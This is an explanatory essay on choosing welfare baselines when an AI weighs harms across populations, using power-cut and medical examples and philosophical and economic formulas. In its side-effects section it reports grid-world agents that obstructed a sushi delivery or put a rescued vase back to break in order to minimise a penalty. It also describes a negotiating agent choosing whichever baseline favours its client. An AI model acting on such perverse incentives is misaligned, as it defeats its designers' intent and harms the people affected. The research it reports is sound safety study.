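# Whose Welfare Baseline Should an AI Use When Weighing Harms Across Populations?

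## What is a welfare baseline, and why does the choice change the answer?

A welfare baseline is the level or situation from which someone measures a gain or harm to a person. An AI system that advises a government, shares out aid or negotiates compensation may have to judge whether a loss in one place is worse than a loss in another. It can measure each loss from what people there normally expect, from what they would otherwise have had, or from a minimum that is the same for everyone. Two analysts who agree on every fact can still disagree about who is harmed more because they use different baselines.

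Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes this from other kinds of value using the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but doesn't benefit the painting. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists say it includes goods that count whether or not the person wants them. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2022) notes that welfare can also be measured at a single time or over a whole life. The choice of theory matters when comparing populations, because someone who is content with very little may be doing well on one theory and badly on another.

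A welfarist objective is a goal that ranks outcomes only by the welfare of those affected. The philosopher Ben Bramble, in *Welfarism*, defines the underlying view as one on which facts about how individuals are faring fully determine which of two possible worlds is better. An AI with such an objective would care about a broken promise or a violated right only so far as somebody's life went worse because of it. It need not be utilitarian, that is, it need not just add everyone's welfare together. It could be prioritarian, and give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. (The rule that turns everyone's welfare into one ranking is a social welfare function, and a later section takes up the choice among them.)

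Either way the AI has to make interpersonal comparisons, judgments that one person's welfare, gain or loss is greater than another's. People make them all the time. *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* (Fischer and Sebo, 2023) gives the example of a doctor with two patients, one with a severed artery and one with a papercut, where nobody doubts which has more at stake. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes comparisons of levels ("She is worse off than he is") from comparisons of differences ("She would lose more than he would"). A utilitarian needs comparisons of differences, while someone who judges a society by its worst-off members, as the political philosopher John Rawls proposed, needs comparisons of levels. Harsanyi thought economists had exaggerated the difficulty of both, at least for life's ordinary pleasures and calamities, but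 he expected significant errors when the people compared have a very different cultural and social background from the person judging, which is normally the case when an AI compares populations.

### Comparison, scale and weight

When people dispute who is harmed more, they often conflate three choices: the situation a harm is compared with, the scale it is measured on, and the weight it is then given.

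Nigeria's electricity tariffs show how the choice of baseline changes who counts as harmed. The regulator, NERC, sorts customers into bands by the hours of supply that distribution companies commit to deliver, and Band A customers should get at least 20 hours a day. Gas shortages and vandalism cut supply in February and March 2026, and NERC ordered compensation for Band A customers whose supply fell short, including those who still received between 18 and 20 hours, according to Arise News' *NERC Orders Discos To Compensate Band A Customers Over Power Shortfalls* (2026). BusinessDay reports that the poorest customers under the same tariff system get less than four hours a day. A household with 18 hours can therefore have a recognised loss while a household with four has none, if its feeder (a local supply line) met its low commitment. The contractual reason is that Band A customers pay higher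 rates, but a shortfall from committed hours is a poor measure of whose life is going worse for lack of electricity.

The scale is a separate choice. Money is the most convenient scale, and the usual method is to ask what people would pay to avoid the loss. Fischer and Sebo accept this as some evidence of how much a person is suffering, but only when the people compared have equal resources, which rich and poor populations do not. Baik, Davis and colleagues, in *Estimating what US residential customers are willing to pay for resilience*, cite work suggesting that willingness to pay for preventing risks rises with income, so a money scale can understate what poorer people lose. Reported satisfaction avoids the problem of unequal resources, but some people overstate their pain and others understate it. A third kind of scale measures what philosophers call capabilities, meaning what people have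 a real opportunity to do and be, such as keeping medicine cold or studying after dark.

The choice of scale can also set a baseline implicitly. In *Solving the fair electric load shedding problem in developing countries*, Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues (2019) designed an algorithm for choosing which homes to disconnect when a grid runs short. It builds an hourly profile of each home from up to four weeks of past consumption and divides the profile by that home's own peak, so that every home's neediest hour scores close to 1. Each home's baseline is therefore its own past consumption. They present this as an advantage because it makes homes comparable regardless of how much each consumes. But by their figures, the average electrified household used 570 kilowatt-hours in Nigeria in 2010 and 11,698 in the United States, and on this scale the two would look equally needy at their respective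 peaks.

The last choice is weight, or whose harms should count for more once they have been measured. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) keeps this step separate from measurement. Its model for repairing a grid after a disaster first measures service at each location as the fraction of local demand that is met. It then applies a social vulnerability index, which makes unmet demand count for more in communities less able to cope. An operator could drop the index without changing the measure, or keep the index and measure service in hours instead. Engineers have not settled on one way to weight harms either. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds notions of fairness that range from egalitarian to merit-based.

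### Two districts and four hours of electricity

Suppose an AI manages a power grid during a shortage and must cut four hours of electricity a day from one of two equally large districts. The cut would take North from its normal 24 hours a day to 20, or South from its average of 8 to 4. South's residents are used to days with only 4 hours.

Under a local-expectations standard, harm is a shortfall from what people in that population normally expect. North's residents expect 24 hours and would get 20 after a cut, a shortfall of four. South's residents would get 4 hours, as they already do on bad days, so the standard counts no shortfall and the AI cuts South's hours.

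A counterfactual baseline is what each district would have had if the AI had followed some default, here no cut at all. Measured in hours, the options tie, since either district would lose four. This seems wrong to most people, because losing half of one's electricity looks worse than losing a sixth. Logarithmic utility, where utility is a number that stands for welfare, reflects this difference. If the utility of *h* hours is ln(*h*), each further hour adds less than the one before, and equal proportional losses count equally. North would then lose ln(24/20) = 0.18 and South would lose ln(8/4) = 0.69, nearly four times as much, so the AI cuts North.

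An absolute standard uses one scale, or one minimum, for every population. Suppose clinics need 6 hours a day to keep their vaccine refrigerators cold. North, at 20 hours, is far above that minimum and South, at 4, is two hours below it, so the AI again cuts North.

| How the AI measures harm | If North loses 4 hours | If South loses 4 hours | The AI cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from local expectations | 4 hours | none | South |
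| Loss from the no-cut counterfactual, logarithmic utility | 0.18 | 0.69 | North |
| Shortfall from a 6-hour minimum | none | 2 hours | North |

These results are less solid than they look in the table. The local-expectations verdict assumes that South expects only the hours it gets on its bad days. If the AI uses South's average of 8 hours instead, South also falls four hours short and the districts tie. The logarithm is an assumption too, but South is the bigger loser on any curve where each extra hour matters less than the one before, provided the same curve fits both districts. With square roots, South's loss is about twice North's instead of nearly four times. The assumption of a shared curve is the interpersonal comparison, and it could be false, since North may have lifts, electric heating and people on home medical equipment. If the AI keeps the no-cut counterfactual but measures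 losses in money, and North's residents are richer and would pay more to avoid the cut, North becomes the bigger loser and the cut goes to South.

The six-hour minimum depends on an assumption about the clinics' refrigerators. The World Health Organization's specification for vaccine refrigerators on intermittent mains power, WHO (2020), covers places with 8 to 20 hours of reliable electricity a day and places with less than 8, and notes that some technologies may work with as little as 4. If South's clinics have refrigerators that need only 4 hours, neither district falls below the minimum, and this standard gives no reason to prefer either cut.

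The example also shows that weights cannot correct a baseline that records no harm. On the logarithmic scale, an AI could reverse the verdict by counting North's losses about 3.8 times as heavily as South's. Under local expectations, South's measured harm is zero, and it stays zero however heavily the AI weights losses to the worse off.

An AI that simply maximises total welfare on a fixed scale does not need a baseline. If it cuts North, the total is ln(20) + ln(8), or 5.08. If it cuts South, the total is ln(24) + ln(4), or 4.56. Subtracting a starting point from each district's welfare lowers both totals by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Harsanyi observes more generally that adding people's utilities requires common units but no common zero. A baseline matters when the AI treats outcomes above it differently from outcomes below it. The local-expectations standard does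 this by counting South's hours below 4 as a loss and its hours above 4 as nothing. If it had also counted the four hours above expectation that South gets when North takes the cut, the districts would have tied. A rule that counted those extra hours at a lower rate than hours lost would have a similar but weaker effect. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more than an equal gain, works this way.

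### The case for local expectations, and for an absolute standard

People build their lives around the service they expect. A North family that has never had a blackout owns no generator and cooks with electricity, while a South family has a gas stove and knows which chores to do when the power is on. A four-hour blackout may well disrupt the North family more. There is also survey evidence that people value the service they are used to. *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991) studied how California households valued reliable electricity, and *Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reports the result. The study compared two groups with similar incomes, one of which had much more reliable service. Each group ranked six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 percent ranked their own service first, as did 58.3 percent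 of the low-reliability group. Only 5.8 percent of the low-reliability group chose the better service at rates 30 percent higher. An AI that overrode that group's ranking would be claiming that people it had never met misjudge their own lives, and Harsanyi's warning about errors across cultures applies to the AI's judgment at least as much as to theirs.

The survey is limited as evidence of welfare. Kahneman and colleagues attributed its results mainly to status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has, though they could not rule out that the low-reliability group had learned to cope with outages. If bias explains most of the results, many households would have ranked the options in the opposite order if they had started with the other service.

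Defenders of an absolute standard point out that some harms don't depend on what people expect. WHO's specification sets an acceptable storage range of 2 to 8 degrees Celsius for vaccines, with only brief excursions outside it, and a vaccine that spoils in South leaves a child as unprotected as one that spoils in North. They also argue that expectations largely reflect past supply, so a rule that assigns each cut to the people who expect least will assign it to those who have already had the most cuts, lowering their expectations further. After a year at 4 hours a day, South's residents may be used to days with none, and the next cut will seem harmless too.

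Nigeria's electricity rules contain a small version of this mechanism. Under an April 2026 order to one distribution company, a Band A feeder that misses its committed level of supply for seven consecutive days drops automatically to the level it actually received (NERC, 2026). The downgrade is reasonable because lower bands pay lower rates, but it also lowers the level from which the next shortfall is measured. For the February and March shortages, the regulator suspended the rule and left the affected feeders in Band A.

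### Where an AI meets the choice

The wording of a policy question may already set the baseline. An official who asks a chatbot which district a power cut would "disrupt most compared with normal" has chosen local expectations as the baseline, perhaps without meaning to, and a model that answers the question as put will recommend South. If the official asks only which cut would do less harm, the model has to choose a baseline itself and may not disclose that it did.

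Aid allocation raises the same problem with higher stakes. A system that ranks drought-hit regions for food deliveries might measure how far food consumption has dropped below each region's five-year average. A region where people used to eat well can then rank above one where people were hungry before the drought and are now slightly hungrier. Ranking by the distance below a fixed nutritional minimum can reverse the order.

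An AI agent negotiating compensation for one party has a reason to argue for whichever baseline suits its client. If a mine poisons a river used by two villages and the company's agent proposes to replace lost earnings, the poorer village receives less for the same damage because its people earned less. The villagers' agent could answer that both villages have lost the same clean water. It could also dispute the earnings figure if an earlier spill had already driven the fish away and the company wants to count from the year after that spill.

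## When an action harms someone, what is their outcome compared with?

The mining company and the villagers disagree about which year to count losses from, and philosophers disagree in a similar way about harm in general. Some compare a person's outcome with how the person was doing before the action, some with how the person would have done without it, and some hold that certain conditions are harmful without any comparison. Each view seems wrong in at least one case.

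### Worse than before, worse than otherwise, or simply bad

The simplest view, that an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were before, counts some helpful actions as harmful. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, repeats a counterexample from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. A terminally ill patient faces steadily worsening pain, and the best treatment also causes pain, but less than the illness would have. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, yet the doctor has clearly helped. An AI running a power grid could be wrongly blamed for the same reason. If a failing transformer was about to cut South's power from 8 hours a day to 2, and the AI's repairs keep it at 4, South has four fewer hours a day than last week but two more than it would have had without the repairs.

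*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) reports that the most widely accepted view is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. This counterfactual baseline gives the right answer in the doctor's case but has trouble with preemption, where one cause produces a bad outcome before another can. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have been dead either way, so on this view the heart attack did not harm him. In the paper's military version, a drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake when a rebel group was about to kill everyone in it. The counterfactual baseline implies that the drone harmed nobody, which few people would accept.

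The counterfactual view also makes it hard to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the view implies that Batman harmed him, which sounds wrong. The problem is larger for an AI that allocates food aid, because every region it passes over would have been better off with the food.

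Other philosophers, including Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman, drop the comparison. On Harman's account, someone who causes another person pain, disease, disability or death has harmed that person, whatever the alternative was. This gives the right answer about Batman's heart attack, and it is the account closest to an absolute standard, since causing a disease counts as harm in any population. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich and not in a bad state. But the formula they quote from Harman lists only sufficient conditions for harm, so the lottery case shows only that it is incomplete. Their stronger objection is that anyone who calls a state bad in itself has to choose a level of utility below which states count as bad, and that level is itself a baseline.

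### Harm relative to a chosen alternative

Norcross concludes from cases like these that there are no plain facts about who harms whom. On his view, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and the conversation helps to determine which alternative that is. In an example of his that Eggleston quotes, Norcross's father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. People can truly say that the will harmed him if they are discussing his plans for the whole estate, or that it benefited him if they are discussing his conduct.

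Norcross's main argument is that "if the act had not happened" is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent did nothing, that the agent was never there, or that the agent did whatever they were most likely to do instead. He imagines a scientist who gives a passer-by control of a hundred buttons. If she presses none, a victim suffers excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the agony slightly, button 98 reduces it slightly more, and so on down to button 0, which spares the victim completely. The passer-by presses 99. Compared with doing nothing or being absent, she has benefited the victim, which Norcross finds absurd because button 0 was just as easy to press. The third reading has a similar problem, since it implies that a violent man benefits his victim whenever he would otherwise have been more violent.

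Eggleston gives up that last reading and defends the other two. He says that pressing 99 was a benefit, though a tiny one that reflects terribly on the person who chose it. To test this, he adds eleven buttons: button 100 has the same result as pressing nothing, and buttons 101 to 110 cause still more pain. Pressing 99 now looks less like a harm, but its effect on the victim hasn't changed, and he thinks a good account should give the same verdict in both cases. He also objects that Norcross misdescribes how the word "harm" works. On Norcross's view, someone could truthfully call an act harmful on Monday and truthfully deny it on Tuesday, without learning anything new about the act. English speakers know that what "here" and "I" refer to depends on context, but they don't think "harm" works that way.

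Norcross (2025) replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that people have missed a word's dependence on context before. Many people used to think, for example, that the standards for "polite" and "sacrilegious" were universal. He adds that in almost any conversation about the buttons, the alternative would be button 0, however many worse buttons there were, so his verdict is stable too. He also argues that if pressing 99 counts as a benefit without making the choice any less bad, calling it a benefit makes no moral difference.

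His last case is the most relevant to AI. Suppose a second bystander would have pressed button 0 but wandered off on seeing the passer-by at the controls. Pressing 99 still benefits the victim compared with doing nothing, but it harms the victim compared with the passer-by's absence, so Eggleston's two readings conflict. An AI is usually in this position. For example, if a ministry had not installed an AI to ration electricity, an engineer would have been doing the job. Eggleston is right to want stable verdicts, since anyone could steer an AI whose judgments of harm shifted with the wording of a question. But he gets stability only by fixing one reading, and he declines to choose between the two.

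### A formula for expected harm

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual view into a formula that an AI can use. It requires a causal model, which specifies what would happen to the same person under each possible action, and a utility function. It also requires a default action, written ā, to compare with the action *a* that the AI is considering. Leaving out background circumstances, the expected harm of *a* is

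E[harm of *a*] = Σ P(*Yₐ* = *y*, *Y*ā = *y′*) × max{0, *U*(ā, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *y*)}

Here *y* is the person's outcome under *a*, *y′* is the same person's outcome under the default, and the sum runs over every pair of outcomes. The "max" means only losses count, so one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the remaining 20 percent through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are identical, so an AI that maximised survival would be indifferent between the two.

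Suppose the default is no treatment, and survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without treatment. The model treats the allergy as independent of natural recovery, so these patients are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the total, and the expected harm is 0.1. This harm cannot be calculated from survival rates alone. If 50 percent of patients survive untreated and 80 percent survive with a drug, the drug could be killing anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of all patients who take it, counting only those who would have lived without it.

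The same causal model also gives the harm relative to other defaults. Each figure in the table is the share of patients who die under an action but would have lived under the default.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 becomes the harmful drug, even though the drugs and patients are the same. The first column shows why a default often reflects a duty. A passing stranger who gives a patient nothing does no harm compared with no treatment, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 does harm by giving nothing, because the natural comparison is with the treatment the doctor owed.

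As with total welfare in the electricity example, the default makes no difference to an AI that only maximises expected utility. Richens and colleagues prove this by showing that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. They propose instead to maximise *U* − *k* × harm, where *k* is the strength of the AI's aversion to harm (the letter is changed from theirs), so that a harm counts 1 + *k* times as much as an equal benefit. With any positive *k*, the AI picks treatment 1 when the default is no treatment and treatment 2 when the default is treatment 2. The extra weight can be worthwhile. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent.

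A designer could try to avoid choosing a default by comparing the available actions with one another. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing two actions by how many individuals would do worse under the one that is better on average. Pairwise comparison becomes unreliable with three or more options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe three tuberculosis treatments where B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. This can happen when different patients respond best to different treatments, just as majority votes among three candidates can form a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility. A single fixed default would also remove the cycle, since each treatment would then have one harm score, but someone would have to choose that default.

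In cases of preemption, where one harmful act prevents another, the modeller must also choose whether to count the prevention. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who takes one dollar from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from taking two. They compare this with a shooter who painlessly kills a captive moments before a torturer would have killed him slowly. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and many would say that the shooter did not harm the captive. The formula can match both judgments if the modeller ignores the effect on the second wrongdoer in the first case and includes it in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result.

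### A default level of utility

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, *d*, the level of welfare below which a person's outcome can count as harm. An action harms someone if the person ends up below *d* and the action caused that outcome instead of a better one. Their test of causation is broader than asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway, and it lets them hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. The heart attack then counts as the cause of his death and as a harm.

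The default utility also separates harm from failing to benefit. Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so *d* is his welfare without them, and Batman doesn't harm him by keeping his own clubs. But if Robin has caddied for Batman for years and received new clubs every season, *d* is plausibly Robin's welfare with the clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They stipulate that the causal structure and the utilities can be the same in both countries, so the difference in harm comes entirely from *d*.

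In a companion paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, measure how much harm an action does. If *u* is the person's actual utility and *u′* is the utility that the alternative would have brought, the harm is

max{0, min(*d*, *u′*) − *u*}

To apply the formula to the electricity example, suppose a third district, East, had power all day until a storm last month and now gets 8 hours, the same as South. The AI cuts both districts to 4 hours, so each falls from ln(8) = 2.08 to ln(4) = 1.39 on the logarithmic scale. South's residents are used to days with 4 hours, so an AI following local expectations sets their *d* at 1.39, and the harm is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. East's residents still expect 24 hours, so their *d* is ln(24) = 3.18. The smaller of 3.18 and 2.08 is 2.08, and the harm is 2.08 − 1.39 = 0.69. Only East is harmed under the formula, although both districts lose four hours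 and keep four. If the AI raised South's *d* to East's level, South's harm would also be 0.69.

Beckers and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage, but one of their examples shows its drawback. A doctor can prescribe medication that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) or perform surgery that fully cures the patient (utility 1) but has a small probability *p* of killing them. If *d* is 1, the medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery does an expected harm of *p*, so surgery is less harmful whenever *p* is below one half. Beckers and colleagues suggest lowering *d* to 0.5 if the patient has grown used to the medication. The medication then does no harm, surgery does an expected harm of 0.5*p*, and the doctor should leave the patient on the medication. That is reasonable for a patient who is content and would rather not take the risk. But by the same reasoning, failing to treat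 a population that has lived with untreated illness for generations would count as harmless.

Their model for whole societies gives each person a separate default utility and adds a penalty when the average harm to an identified group is much higher than the average for everyone. Like heavier weights, this penalty would not help South, whose measured harm is zero. Their example of forced organ donation shows how much the result depends on the default. A hospital could kill one healthy visitor, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. They set each person's default at that person's current health, so killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. If the default for the five patients were instead a normal healthy life, refusing the transplants would harm five people and killing Billy would harm one. Most people reject that result, but nothing in the formula justifies the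 first default. Choosing it requires a view about what people are entitled to, which is also what divides people over taxation.

The two teams disagree about whether to compare outcomes with a default action or a default utility. Beckers and colleagues point out that a default action can never count as harmful. If a doctor gives the standard drug and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, comparing the drug with itself shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the right comparison in that case is with no treatment. They object to default utilities with a case in which someone steals Bob's only dollar and a colleague reimburses him in full. Bob ends up with one dollar, so the theft counts as a harm only if his default is set higher than the amount he ever had. In both cases, avoiding the counterexample means changing the default.

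### Side effects, and the problem of doing nothing

Engineers face a similar choice when they try to stop an AI from causing damage it was never told to avoid. A common approach is to subtract from the AI's reward a penalty proportional to how far the world has moved from a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines on simple learning agents in small grid worlds and found that two of them gave the agents an incentive to behave badly.

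The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, which corresponds to the "worse than before" view of harm. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal without touching the dish, but once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. Under two of the three penalties tested, the agent took the sushi off the belt. An AI managing a region's resources with this baseline would have a reason to keep each population as it was on the first day, even if that meant obstructing changes people were making for themselves.

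The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It removes the agent's reason to interfere with the sushi, but gives it a reason to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. A grid AI that had restored South's power after a storm would likewise have a reason to cut it again.

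Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has done so far. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing a rescue, and it behaved well in the sushi and vase tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline for the same reasons. The baseline can miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, unless the designer also simulates what would follow from each choice. It also gives the agent no reason to repair old damage. Once an AI has cut South to 4 hours, the next comparison starts from those 4 hours, as with the automatic downgrades in Nigeria's tariff bands.

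A more serious problem with using inaction as the baseline is that doing nothing may be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road. If it stopped steering at any moment, the car would crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the passengers, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Norcross's passer-by gets credit for pressing button 99 for the same reason. An AI controlling a power grid is in a similar position, since the whole network might fail if it stopped balancing supply and demand. If the baseline were a blackout, leaving South with one hour of power a day would not count as harming South.

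*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead compares the outcome of deploying an AI with what would have happened without one. It calls the AI's performance detrimental if the outcome is worse by the designer's preferences. To distinguish a catastrophe from a knocked-over vase, it adds a second reference value, which is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Both reference values describe the world as a whole, so an AI could stay above either one while leaving one population much worse off. The comparison with no AI also depends on who or what would have done the job in its place, as Norcross's second bystander shows.

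The parties can also agree on the baseline. For AI agents that make payments or edit databases, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) measures side effects against a null action or an action specified in a contract. A contract signed in advance would stop an operator from choosing a flattering baseline afterwards, but people in South who never signed it would have no say in its terms.

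All of these definitions need a baseline as an input, and none supplies one. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for finding the default action, Beckers and colleagues decline to give a recipe for the default utility, and Krakovna and colleagues say that a better version of inaction is hard to define without reference to a particular task. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, also take the baseline decision as given, and show that even then an observer can only put bounds on how much harm an AI believes it is causing.

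## Are losses measured from people's expectations real losses of welfare?

The formulas for harm don't specify a baseline, so whoever uses them must choose one. Behavioural economics offers the reference point, which is the level each person treats as neutral, so that anything below it feels like a loss. An AI that maximises total welfare on a fixed scale needs no baseline unless welfare itself depends on one, as it would if having less than their reference point in itself made people worse off. There is good evidence that people often choose as if losses mattered more than equal gains, but economists have not settled whether the extra weight reflects a real effect on welfare or a mistake people make when choosing.

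### How reference-dependent utility works

In the standard economic model, people judge a bet by the total wealth it could leave them with. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) reviews Matthew Rabin's proof that this model cannot explain ordinary caution. Suppose a person would turn down a coin flip that loses $100 or gains $110, however rich they were. The model implies that they would also turn down a coin flip that loses $1,000 or gains any sum at all, which is absurd.

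Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, avoids the problem by having people judge changes from a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the value of gaining or losing an amount *x*:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss

The 2.25 is λ, the ratio of the weight on a loss to the weight on an equal gain. A $100 gain has a value of 57.5, and a $100 loss has a value of −129.5. The exponent makes each further dollar matter a little less, so a second $100 gained adds 48.4.

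Both numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the typical student wanted an even chance of winning $202. Tversky and Kahneman checked that the reference point caused this. In one problem, the students wanted about $2.07 of extra possible gain for each extra dollar of possible loss. When the researchers added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose money, the ratio fell to 0.97. In a second problem, it fell from 2.01 to 1.35.

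Prospect theory does not say where the reference point comes from. It could be what a person has now, or had last year, or was promised. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that it is what the person recently expected, provided the expectation was rational. They also kept the ordinary utility of consumption, *u*, and added feelings of gain and loss to it. When a person expected exactly *r* and gets *x*, total utility is

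*u*(*x*) + η[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*r*)] if *x* is at least *r*

*u*(*x*) + ηλ[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*r*)] if *x* is below *r*

where η is the importance of gains and losses compared with consumption itself.

In the district example, the utility of electricity is logarithmic, with η = 1 and λ = 2. A South resident who expects 8 hours and gets 8 has a utility of ln(8) = 2.08. If only 4 hours arrive, consumption utility falls to 1.39 and the feeling of loss subtracts another 2 × 0.69, leaving a total of zero, a loss of 2.08. A resident who expected 4 hours and gets 8 goes from 1.39 to 2.77, a gain of 1.39. The loss is 1.5 times the gain rather than twice, because consumption utility changes by the same 0.69 in both directions. A resident who had known for months that the supply would be 4 hours loses only the 0.69 of consumption utility.

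How fast the reference point moves therefore matters. Dean (2022), in *Reference Dependent Preferences*, summarises a study by Thakral and Tô of when taxi drivers stop work for the day. Earning 10 percent more than usual made drivers 10 percent more likely to stop if the extra money came in the last hour of the shift, but made no difference if it came in the first four hours. The drivers had apparently adjusted their expectations to include the earlier windfall. Daily takings are very different from electricity or food, but the study gives us reason not to assume that people measure losses from a level they enjoyed years ago.

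### Paying to keep something and accepting money to lose it

An AI that values harms in money has to choose between two measures. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get or keep something, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to part with it. Willingness to accept is usually higher. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, cite a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which people valued a coffee mug differently depending on whether the experimenters had told them they already owned it. Loss aversion explains this if an owner sees giving up the mug as a loss and a buyer sees getting it as a gain.

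The buyer might also see the payment as a loss, which would lower willingness to pay. Experimenters can separate the two effects with a third question that asks people to choose between receiving the mug and receiving money. According to Reck and Seibold, the answers tend to be closer to willingness to pay than to willingness to accept, so people seem to mind giving up goods more than giving up cash.

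The size of the gap probably isn't constant. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, argues on theoretical grounds that the gap can disappear as the scale of a transaction changes only if λ moves towards 1. An AI that multiplied every loss by 2.25, from a mug to a water supply, would be assuming that λ is the same at every scale.

Expectations also affect the money figures. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, people will pay more for a good if they thought they would probably buy it. North's residents, who take constant power for granted, might offer more to keep it than South's residents would to get it, even if both groups had the same incomes and would get the same use from it.

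Economists have two standard ways to measure a harm in money, and both depend on a baseline even when nobody is loss averse. Compensating variation is the payment that would restore people's original welfare after the harm, or what they would accept to put up with it. Its baseline is their welfare before the harm. Equivalent variation is the sum whose loss would be as bad for them as the harm, or what they would pay to prevent it. Its baseline is their welfare after the harm.

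The two can give different answers about which district loses more. Suppose a North household has 400 euros a month and a South household has 100, and each household's utility is the logarithm of its money plus the logarithm of its hours of electricity. This formula has no reference point. A cut would take North from 24 hours to 20, or South from 8 to 4.

| Measure of the loss | North household | South household |
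|---|---|---|
| Compensating variation (accept the cut) | €80 | €100 |
| Equivalent variation (pay to prevent it) | €67 | €50 |

South's household would need 100 euros because halving its hours cancels out a doubling of its money. But it can offer only 50 to prevent the cut, because it has so little money. An AI will cut North's hours if it asks how much compensation people would need, and South's if it asks how much they would pay to prevent the cut. Choosing between these measures partly means deciding what people are entitled to. If residents have a right to their present hours, the relevant figure is what they would accept to give them up. In the dispute over the poisoned river, the villagers' agent would ask for compensating variation and the company's agent would offer equivalent variation.

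### Is the extra weight part of welfare?

O'Donoghue and Sprenger think it is natural to count gain-loss utility as part of welfare if it represents true feelings of pleasure and pain. There is some evidence that it does. Reck and Seibold review psychological studies in which people who use strategies to regulate their emotions become less loss averse. It is not clear why these strategies would have that effect if loss aversion were only a miscalculation. Reck and Seibold also review brain studies that associate loss aversion, and the experience of losing, with activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.

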